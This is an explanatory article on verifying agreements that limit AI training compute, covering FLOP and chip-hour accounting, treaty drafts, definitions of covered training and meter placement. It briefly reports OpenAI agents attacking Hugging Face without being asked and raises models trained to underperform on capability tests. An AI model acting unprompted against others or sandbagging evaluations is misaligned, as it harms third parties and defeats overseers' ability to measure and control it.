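# How to verify agreements on compute use in AI training with fixed meters and averaging windows

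## What a compute-use agreement promises and what it takes to check one

A compute-use agreement is a commitment by companies or states to keep the compute they use for defined AI work within a stated amount. Compute is the processing power used to build and run AI systems, and limiting it is one of several proposed ways to slow or steer AI development. Such limits are attractive because computing on this scale requires expensive physical machines, which, unlike ideas, an outsider can in principle find and count. To check an agreement, the parties also have to settle what quantity they are limiting, measure it on every chip that matters, find out how much of it went into the limited kind of work, and agree on the period over which they add up the readings.

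### Chips, operations and hours

AI developers run their systems on specialized chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A large data center holds tens of thousands of these chips. Analysts commonly convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that counts as one Nvidia H100 under an agreed ratio.

The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. The most expensive stage, pretraining, can occupy a cluster for months. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Much of the difficulty of verification arises because the same chip can do either. An inspector who knows that 10,000 chips are busy still can't tell whether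 they are serving customers or training a successor model.

The usual unit for the computation behind a model is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large models take so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. A simpler unit is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. To get from chip-hours to FLOP one needs the chip's peak rate and its utilization, the share of that peak which a real workload achieves:

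total FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent utilization, a reasonable assumption for a large run, one chip-hour yields about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours. At 50 percent, the same run takes about 560,000. Chip-hours measure how long the hardware was busy, while FLOP measure how much arithmetic it did, so each chip-hour yields more FLOP whenever engineers make the software more efficient.

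### Three kinds of commitment

The earliest drafts limited the compute used in a single training run. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty under which states would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy recommendations on extinction risk, sets a global cap at the same 10²⁴ FLOP, which it compares to the size of ChatGPT. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers mostly train in shorter number formats, so the parties would need a conversion rule to apply the thresholds to a real run.

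*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a later draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superhuman AI until someone knows how to make it safe. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. By the draft's estimates, existing models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴) already exceed the ceiling. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. This limit would do a lot to prevent unmonitored runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but very little to prevent those above 10²², because on the assumptions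 above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the upper threshold but only some 18 days to reach the lower one.

A different kind of commitment limits the total compute that a developer or a country uses for covered training in a given period, however many runs that involves. The agreement has to define which work counts as covered training. The limit restricts how fast a developer can train and experiment, but it does not by itself restrict the size of any one model, since the developer may use the whole allowance on a single run.

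The remaining kind of agreement sets the share of compute that must go to particular uses. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the US government require frontier AI companies to spend at least, say, 70 percent of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start low, at perhaps 5 percent, and rise once the scheme seemed to be producing safety work rather than disguised capabilities work. In modeling the effect, the group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly. Requiring companies to spend 100 percent of their compute on inference for outside customers would amount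 to a pause on frontier training.

If a developer doubles its fleet, a 5 percent share becomes twice as much compute, while a fixed total doesn't change. A share also requires measuring both the covered use and all other use, and a developer can improve its percentage by inflating the other use. The AI Futures Project describes a version of this problem in which a company might arrange for an outside customer to generate training data on its models and send the data back, so that work for the next model counts as external inference. It proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data.

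These differences determine whether averaging over time makes sense. Suppose a treaty caps any run at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer spends 0.6 × 10²⁴ on a model in the spring and another 0.6 × 10²⁴ on the same model in the summer. Each season's use is under the cap, and so is the average, but the model has received 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and an idle autumn would not reduce that total. The right test is therefore the running total over the life of the model, which never resets. Miotti's treaty is consistent with this, since it would ban possessing and using a system above the threshold as well as developing it. It would also require states to be able to stop a run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold, which they could not do with a reading taken at the end of a quarter.

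When an agreement limits the total compute used per period, the parties care about pace, and a busy quarter followed by a quiet one may leave the pace where they wanted it. Averaging over several quarters is useful here because training comes in bursts. Without it, a limit tight enough to matter in an average quarter would forbid a large run that the developer could offset with lower use before or after. Averaging also works for a limit on the share of compute used for training, provided the parties add up the covered use and the total use separately and then divide. For example, a developer that uses half of 10 million chip-hours for training in one quarter and a tenth of 100 million in the next has used about 14 percent for training over the two quarters. Averaging the two percentages would wrongly give 30 percent.

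### Who would be bound, and why the question came up in 2026

Both draft treaties would bind states. Under Miotti's draft, the parties would report the amounts and locations of large concentrations of advanced chips and allow independent evaluators to investigate. Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to them. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. The AI Futures Project would begin with American companies under American law and extend the rules to other countries later if it can.

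Such ideas had little to do with what AI companies were asking for until July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project counted over 1,000 signatories a week later, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has since put the number at over 1,300. The signatories worried that companies were close to automating AI research. Compute would then matter more than it did when people did the research, because the number of automated researchers a company could put to work would depend on how many chips it gave them.

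In September Anthropic's chief executive also argued for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did so because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that coordination among competitors raises legal problems, and by November Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had published advice on them in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A government-imposed limit avoids at least some of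 these problems, which is one reason to expect any serious agreement to involve states, if only as the authority behind a promise between companies.

The IFP report is more guarded than the letter. It treats "pacing" as vague and proposes a conditional version that would specify which automated research activities carry severe risks, set thresholds, and give any company that passes one incentives to move compute and staff toward deployment or safety research. IFP also recommends a consortium to prototype verification technology, hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data center. These recommendations suggest that much of the equipment still has to be built.

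On November 30, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation based on five principles, the last of which is pacing. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said a law could pace development either by limiting the compute that companies devote to expanding capabilities or by barring them from training and deploying models past certain capability levels without adequate safety measures. He prefers the second approach. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the same account and adds that he names no specific thresholds.

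So the most prominent industry advocate of pacing considered a compute limit and chose something else. His choice is defensible, because compute is a proxy for what people fear, and better algorithms steadily make it a weaker one. Miotti's treaty provides for a yearly review because he expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time. The AI Futures Project, which favors compute shares as an early step, also finds that a constant share adds most of its extra time at low capability levels, when that time is least valuable.

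The case for limiting compute shares rather than capability is mostly that compute shares are easier to check. A capability threshold needs a measure of capability that the parties trust, and a company could train a model to underperform on the test, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed a measure based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded, according to UA.News, that laboratories calculate it differently. Compute shares are quantitative, and the AI Futures Project notes that a slowdown based on compute would affect all frontier companies equally and leave a government little room to punish one it dislikes.

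Embedded evaluators would help with either approach, but they depend on what companies let them see. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in December that the laboratories had admitted evaluators without giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A meter that reports chip-hours reveals much less about how a model works, but it can also verify much less, and compute limits are worth having only if compliance can be checked in practice.

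A limit on total compute use may not register a delay in training. Anthropic, for example, chose to postpone pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research. Quarterly meter readings would show lower use in the last quarter of 2026 and higher use in the first quarter of 2027. If the run stayed the same size, a total covering both quarters would show no saving.

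None of these proposals had become binding law in the United States by early December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on November 30 that AI legislation had largely stalled there but might move once Democrats took control of Congress in January. A ban on superintelligent AI from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar was also still a bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). These reports cover federal legislation and don't establish whether the European Union, China or any US state has a binding limit on compute use.

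### The idea taken from rivers

States that share a river have faced a similar problem for a century. The supply varies from year to year, each user has reasons to understate what it takes, and nobody can monitor every diversion. Some of their compacts, which are binding agreements between states, measure the flow at one agreed gauge and judge the total over several years, as the Colorado River Compact of 1922 does over ten. The upstream states need not account for each diversion, and one dry year does not put them in breach. For AI, the gauge corresponds to a measurement point, a fixed place, physical or in software, where a verifier reads compute use on behalf of the parties. The run of years corresponds to an averaging window, the number of consecutive periods over which the verifier adds up use and compares it with the limit. Researchers have written about metering AI compute and accounting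 for its use, but no published proposal appears to combine that work with an average over several periods, so the combination rests on the river precedents and arithmetic. Water is easier in one respect, because measuring the flow at a state line does not require establishing what anyone used the water for.

### Developer A

For example, an invented company, Developer A, can use 60,000 H100-equivalents. It owns 20,000 and rents the other 40,000 from two cloud companies. These companies are the operators of the rented chips, meaning the firms that run the data centers. A quarter averages 2,190 hours, which gives the following capacity if every chip runs all the time.

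| | H100-equivalents | Million chip-hours per quarter | Million chip-hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 20,000 | 43.8 | 175.2 |
| Rented from two clouds | 40,000 | 87.6 | 350.4 |
| Total | 60,000 | 131.4 | 525.6 |

Developer A has agreed to use no more than 160 million chip-hours for covered training in any four consecutive quarters, and no more than 60 million in any one quarter. The annual limit has a rolling window, so it applies to every run of four quarters, not just to calendar years. It allows an average of 40 million chip-hours a quarter, and the quarterly cap lets Developer A use up to one and a half times that average in a single quarter. If Developer A uses its full 60 million in one quarter, it has 100 million left for the next three.

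The annual limit is about 30 percent of capacity, close to what a 70 percent minimum for external inference would leave for all other work. The limit is generous by the standards of the treaty drafts. At 40 percent utilization, 160 million chip-hours yield about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 230 runs at the 10²⁴ ceiling. All 60,000 chips together could complete one such run in under twelve hours. An error of 1 percent in the yearly capacity figure, about 5.3 million chip-hours, would be enough to hide seven such runs. A verifier who can check Developer A's total quite well may therefore be unable to check whether single runs stay under that ceiling.

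The table also shows that the rented chips alone could supply more than twice the annual limit, so a meter in Developer A's own data center is not enough to verify compliance, even if it is perfectly accurate. If the company runs its chips at full capacity and keeps to the limit, over 365 million chip-hours a year go to something other than covered training. The verifier has to check that none of those hours were in fact used for covered training. Dean and Larsen have proposed an audit procedure for this. The verifier also has to check that Developer A has no undeclared chips.

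## Choosing the quantity to count

The parties can write the limit in FLOP, chip-hours, or units of electricity, or as a share of the developer's total compute. These options differ in how much a verifier can measure and how much depends on assumptions.

| Quantity | What meters or logs record | What the verifier has to infer | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Number of chips and time in use | How much arithmetic the chips did | Utilization, recomputation, number format |
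| Chip-hours | Number of chips and time in use | What one type of chip is worth against another | Conversion ratios |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours delivered | Which chips ran, and for how long | Cooling, idle chips, differences in efficiency |
| Share of total compute | Chip-hours of every job | Which jobs are covered training | Misclassified jobs, and conversion ratios where chips differ |

### Estimating FLOP

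Developers rarely count operations one by one. They usually estimate the total from the time their hardware was in use:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

A verifier can check the number of chips and how many seconds they ran against records, and the manufacturer publishes the peak rate. Utilization is harder to check because it depends on the developer's software. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a range of 20 to 60 percent for training language models. Chips lose the rest of their capacity while waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

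Developer A's average allowance of 40 million chip-hours a quarter is 1.44 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, this gives the following totals.

| Utilization | FLOP from 40 million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 40 percent | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 percent | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |

The highest total is two-thirds above the lowest, even though the meter reading is the same in every row. Across the full utilization range of 20 to 60 percent, the totals would differ by a factor of three. A developer whose limit is set in FLOP therefore has a reason to claim low utilization, and a verifier would have to study the developer's software to disprove the claim.

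A second way to estimate FLOP starts from the model instead of the hardware. For most language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the weights) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The rule needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and it requires knowing the sizes of the model and its dataset, which developers often keep secret.

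Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average of the two, but they recommend the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. For estimates of 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is about 5.7 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean about 5.3 × 10²⁵. The difference is small, but the agreement's choice of mean could determine whether a developer close to its limit exceeds it.

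### Why honest totals differ

Parties who agree on the facts of a training run can still disagree about how many FLOP it used, for example because they differ on whether to count recomputation. In training, the model first processes some text in a forward pass, then works back through its layers in a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Because activations take up a lot of memory, engineers often discard some of them and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them.

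The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass about four, which gives the factor of six. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, they perform eight operations, although the training method needs only six. Model FLOP utilization counts only the six, while hardware FLOP utilization counts all eight. A run with a model FLOP utilization of 40 percent would have a hardware FLOP utilization of about 53 percent, and 40 million chip-hours would come to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the first measure or 7.7 × 10²⁵ by the second. Repeating only part of the forward pass gives values in between.

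The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act let developers leave recomputation out of the count. But the hardware formula in the guidelines uses average "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind, so a developer that enters hardware utilisation will still count the repeated operations. In Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, "utilisation" is the share of time in which a chip is running any program, which can be close to 100 percent in a run that achieves 40 percent of peak arithmetic.

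Number format matters at least as much. Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the length typically doubles the peak rate. At 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, 40 million chip-hours would yield about 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. A party that counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would report 5.8 × 10²⁵, and a party that counted operations equally and included full recomputation would report 1.5 × 10²⁶. The same meter reading can therefore yield honest totals that differ by a factor of more than 2.5.

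Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, is probably the better convention. Erben and colleagues note that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. Equal counting can be hard to apply when a chip trains one model in 16-bit arithmetic while running another in 8-bit, because the chip's utilization reading does not separate the two. For such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter format's peak rate, which may overstate the total.

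These problems are a good reason to set a limit on total use in chip-hours. A cap on the size of a single run still needs to be in FLOP, because the parties want to know how much training the model received, regardless of how long the hardware took. Under a chip-hour limit, utilization is still useful evidence of what the chips were doing. A run of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 40 million chip-hours at 30 percent utilization but 24 million at 50 percent. A developer that achieves 50 percent but claims 30 percent therefore has 16 million chip-hours to use for something else.

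*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists predicting the best achievable utilization for a given job as an open research problem, so a verifier can't yet rely on an independent estimate. Chip-hours also don't account for efficiency gains, so a developer can get more out of the same allowance by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training or using better algorithms.

### Converting unlike chips

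For a chip-hour total to be meaningful, the parties must specify which chip they are counting and when it is in use. The simplest rule is to count a chip as in use from when the developer's software assigns it to a job until the job releases it. This includes time when chips are waiting or have failed during a run, but the records are easy to check. Failures seem to add little to the total. During Llama 3 training, something failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilization by only about 1 percent.

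Large developers use several kinds of chip. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record the chip type for every job, convert chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the ratios they used. The obvious basis for a ratio is the manufacturer's peak rate in an agreed number format. The published rates for 16-bit arithmetic give roughly these values.

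| Chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 |
| Nvidia GB200, per processor | 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 |

A GB200 module contains two processors, so the ratio is 5 instead of 2.5 if a log lists modules. The ratio also depends on the number format. GB200 processors can calculate in a 4-bit format that the H100 lacks, and comparing each chip's fastest format would give a ratio of about 5 per processor. Peak arithmetic rates also don't reflect differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak rate as the H100 but moves data to and from memory about 40 percent faster, which helps with some jobs much more than others. Testers could run a set of standard jobs on each chip, but the results would depend on which jobs they chose and how well engineers had tuned the software for each chip.

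No single ratio is right for every job, so the parties should agree on one before anyone knows who will gain from it. If Developer A did all its covered training on GB200 processors, a ratio of 2.5 would allow it 64 million processor-hours in any four quarters. A ratio of 2 would allow 80 million and a ratio of 3 about 53 million, so negotiating the ratio after the meters are read would amount to renegotiating the limit.

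The ratios will have to change as manufacturers release new chips and developers adopt new number formats. A workable rule might give each new chip a provisional ratio, based on its published peak rate, before it enters service, and review the ratios every year. A revised ratio would apply from the start of the next quarter, and hours already recorded would keep the old ratio. Otherwise, if a ratio rose from 2.5 to 2.75, the 64 million processor-hours that had put Developer A exactly at its limit would count as 176 million H100-equivalent hours, 10 percent over it.

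Conversion between chip types already matters in US export law. On November 16, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a license before providing chips to a foreign data center that rents Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster. The rule covers both the H100 and GB200 generations. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. On the ratios above, that would be about 300 GB200 processors by 16-bit peak rate, or about 150 by peak rate in each chip's fastest format.

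### Electricity and shares

An advantage of counting electricity is that utilities already meter it. If each H100, together with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 40 million chip-hours use 56 million kilowatt-hours. A verifier who assumed 1.2 kilowatts would infer about 47 million chip-hours from the same bill, an error of 17 percent. The estimate can also be wrong because idle chips draw power and cooling needs vary with the weather.

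A limit in kilowatt-hours would also allow more computation as hardware improved. A GB200 processor can draw about 1.2 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100, but it does two and a half times as much 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly 50% more per kilowatt-hour. Unusual methods could allow far more. Erben and colleagues cite an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with simpler operations and reduces the energy for them by a factor of between 9 and 39. Electricity use, whether taken from bills or from power sensors inside the data center, is therefore more useful as a check on declared chip-hours than as the unit of the limit.

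Expressing the limit as a share of total compute avoids some of these difficulties. If all the chips are alike, the conversion ratio cancels out, because it multiplies both the covered use and the total. But developers often train on their newest chips and serve customers on older ones, so the ratio often still matters. Suppose a developer uses 10 million GB200 processor-hours for training and 60 million H100 hours for serving customers. If each GB200 hour counts as 2 H100 hours, training takes 25 percent of the developer's compute, which is within a 30 percent cap, but if it counts as 3, training takes 33 percent and exceeds the cap.

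A share also depends on what counts toward total compute. An example disclosure by Dean and Larsen assigns 66 percent of a company's compute to improving capabilities and 7 percent to idle chips, which include spares and new racks not yet in service. Excluding idle chips from the total raises the 66 percent to 71 percent. If a rule counted idle chips, a company could lower its percentage by leaving chips switched off.

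### How the European Union counts

The EU already requires some developers to estimate training compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks, although it may argue that the model doesn't belong in this class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 18, 2025) are not legally binding, according to its *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It gained the power to impose fines in August 2026.

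Developers may use the hardware method, the model-based method, or another of their own, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is within the tolerance but above the threshold. A wrong assumption about utilization can cause an error larger than the tolerance. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trained for 370,000 H100 hours comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilization of 50 percent. If the true utilization was 30 percent, the total was about 4 × 10²³, which is 40 percent lower.

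Such a tolerance may be acceptable for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it is far too loose for a quota. Thirty percent of Developer A's annual limit is 48 million chip-hours, more than its average quarterly allowance.

The European Commission generally expects developers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower data, counts toward the cumulative total. So does generating synthetic data, which is training data produced by an AI model, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It need not count evaluations, exploratory research that only informed its staff, or failed experiments in data generation. It may also omit the compute used to train reward models, which score another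 model's answers, and any larger model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate.

A company that modifies another company's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have used a fixed amount instead. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new model, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A limit on a developer's total compute use needs neither test, because it includes the compute used to modify a model no matter who built the original.

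Erben and colleagues, whose views are not the Commission's, would count less. They include compute that directly updates the final model's weights and compute that depends on that model's state during training. They exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, partly because an auditor can't reliably tell which model generated the data, though they concede that the Act names synthetic data generation. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20 percent of training compute. Twenty percent of Developer A's limit would be 32 million chip-hours a year.

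Combined models are another point of disagreement. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Commission's rule would count 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10²⁵. They recognize that a developer could exploit this to hide compute but see no evidence that anyone does.

### What counts as covered training

The EU counts compute in order to classify a model, so it can leave out research that never became part of that model. An agreement to limit a developer's pace can't easily leave that research out, because developers learn to build better models by running experiments. This is the main reason not to simply copy the EU's list.

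The narrowest definition covers only the final pretraining run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the usual meaning of "training compute" but says no agreed standard exists. This definition would have missed much of the recent progress in AI. OpenAI's published measure of how well its models predict text mostly reflects pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that this measure differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and to the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

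Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use most of the compute. In AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹. A rule that exempted all inference would have missed more than 99 percent of that compute. The share in language models is much smaller but can still be large. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 20 percent of its compute after pretraining.

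Compute used for experiments is harder to classify. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", but that wording fits poorly when AI systems run the experiments and apply the results themselves.

Counting the compute used to generate data raises a question of fairness as well as evasion. Suppose one developer generates its training data and another buys similar data from an outside company. If only the first has to count the compute, the second has more left for training. Erben and colleagues object to this distinction and would exclude reusable data in both cases. Under the Commission's exemption for public data, a developer could avoid counting a dataset by publishing it, if it were willing to share the data with its competitors.

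Dean and Larsen use a much broader category, capabilities compute, which they define as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also improves safety. This compute mainly goes to experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They also set apart customer inference that feeds back into training, even if the developer paraphrases the outputs first.

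The table applies the different definitions to an invented quarter at another developer, with compute measured in millions of chip-hours. It includes reinforcement learning under the Commission's general rule, which is an interpretation because the guidelines don't name reinforcement learning.

| Work | Final pretraining only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Dean and Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
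| Pretraining the final model | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning on it, including attempts | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Generating private, reusable data | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploratory experiments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Training separate reward models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **20** | **26** | **40** |

The definition changes the total by more than any of the technical conventions, and no improvement in meters would narrow the gap.

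Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as developers can't use exempt internal compute to advance capabilities substantially. That is reasonable for judging whether AI development has slowed, but less satisfactory when a developer is 2 million chip-hours over a limit and disputes how one project was classified. Their terms leave room for such a dispute because capabilities work has "any" positive effect and exempt research has "minimal" effects, so a project with a small effect fits both.

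IFP's conditional version of pacing covers only specified automated research activities. It would interfere less with ordinary research, but developers would have an incentive to describe their projects as something not on the list. The opposite approach is to list the exempt uses and count everything else. The AI Futures Project's 100 percent inference requirement is an extreme case, in which inference is the only permitted use.

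Developer A's agreement takes the second approach. It exempts serving customers, running the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse, evaluating models, and safety research that the verifier has approved in advance as having minimal effects on capabilities. Everything else Developer A runs is covered training, including experiments and the inference that produces attempts for reinforcement learning. If a project serves both an exempt purpose and a covered one, all of its chip-hours count. This is harsh on some safety research, but the verifier doesn't have to divide the chip-hours between the two purposes.

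Exempt work can become covered later. Developer A might answer customers' questions in the first quarter and decide in the third to train a model on the answers. The chip-hours used to produce those answers then count in the third quarter, when the training begins, so the parties don't have to reopen a settled quarter. This works only if Developer A keeps records that link its training data to the jobs that produced it.

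## Placing the meters

Developer A's limit is in chip-hours, so the verifier has to know which chips the company can use and how long each one was in use. Five places in and around a data center each supply part of this information.

| Measurement point | What it reads | Who controls it | What it could reveal | Works on installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | Power, temperature, clock speed, memory use | Operator | Type of work, but not code, weights or data | Yes, but an operator can forge the readings |
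| Server's network link | Data passing between servers | Verifier and operator, if both have vetted the device | Potentially code, weights and data | Partly, with added devices |
| Job scheduler's log | Which job held which chips, and when | Operator | Size and timing of projects | Yes |
| Power feed of a rack or hall | Electricity drawn | Verifier, if it owns and seals the meter | Level and rhythm of activity | Yes |
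| Site boundary | Total electricity, chips entering and leaving | Utility and inspectors | Size and growth of the site | Yes |

### From the chip to the site boundary

Nvidia's AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), have built-in counters that software can read without noticeably slowing the work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these readings once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine GPU models, using only these readings, but it mistook about 3 percent of the other work for training. At that rate, a verifier relying on the classifier would mislabel about 11 million of the 365 million exempt chip-hours that Developer A can run in a year.

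A more serious problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this is prevented by protected hardware, which is not yet available. Their method is more useful to a cloud company checking its customers, because customers don't control the host machine.

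A network tap copies the data that passes between servers. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, so the traffic is good evidence of what they are doing, although a tap on a server's outside link misses any work that stays within that server. The traffic can also contain code and model weights, which probably makes taps the hardest meters for a developer to accept. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which separate subsystems control what information can leave the taps, so that rival states don't have to agree on chips they both trust.

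The parties could restrict the link instead of reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the updates that chips exchange in training, so the group could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

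The job scheduler is the software that assigns chips to jobs. Its log is the only one of the five sources that records chip-hours directly. But the operator keeps the log and can leave a job out, so the verifier should treat it as a declaration to test against other evidence.

Electricity use is harder to misreport if the verifier owns the meter. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server. A chip working hard draws much more power than an idle one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle Nvidia A100, which has a rated maximum of 400 watts, drew between 63 and 96 watts in the laboratory, depending partly on what it had just been doing. However, a chip waiting for data in the middle of a job may look idle on the meter, so power readings and the scheduler's log will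 never match perfectly.

A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole hall, but their readings include power used by ordinary processors, network equipment and perhaps cooling, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. Metering every chip separately avoids most of the resulting error but could require a device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. Metering each rack or server is a reasonable compromise.

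The electricity company's meter at the site boundary records total consumption. Inspectors can also count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this immediately if they had access. Even without a meter, the count limits how much compute a developer can use, since Developer A's 20,000 owned chips can't contribute more than 43.8 million chip-hours a quarter.

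Developer A's official measurements should therefore come from the power feeds of its racks and an inspected count of the chips. The scheduler's log would supply the detail, and the hall and site meters would serve as checks. The two cloud companies must consent before the same arrangement can be used at the rented sites.

### Estimating use with sensors outside the chip

Baker and colleagues call devices such as power meters "analog sensors" because they measure physical quantities instead of reading the chip's own records. None of these sensors directly measures how much arithmetic a chip does. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the sensor readings with the developer's declarations. Each method uses cautious assumptions so that a developer can't gain hidden compute by being more efficient than the verifier expected.

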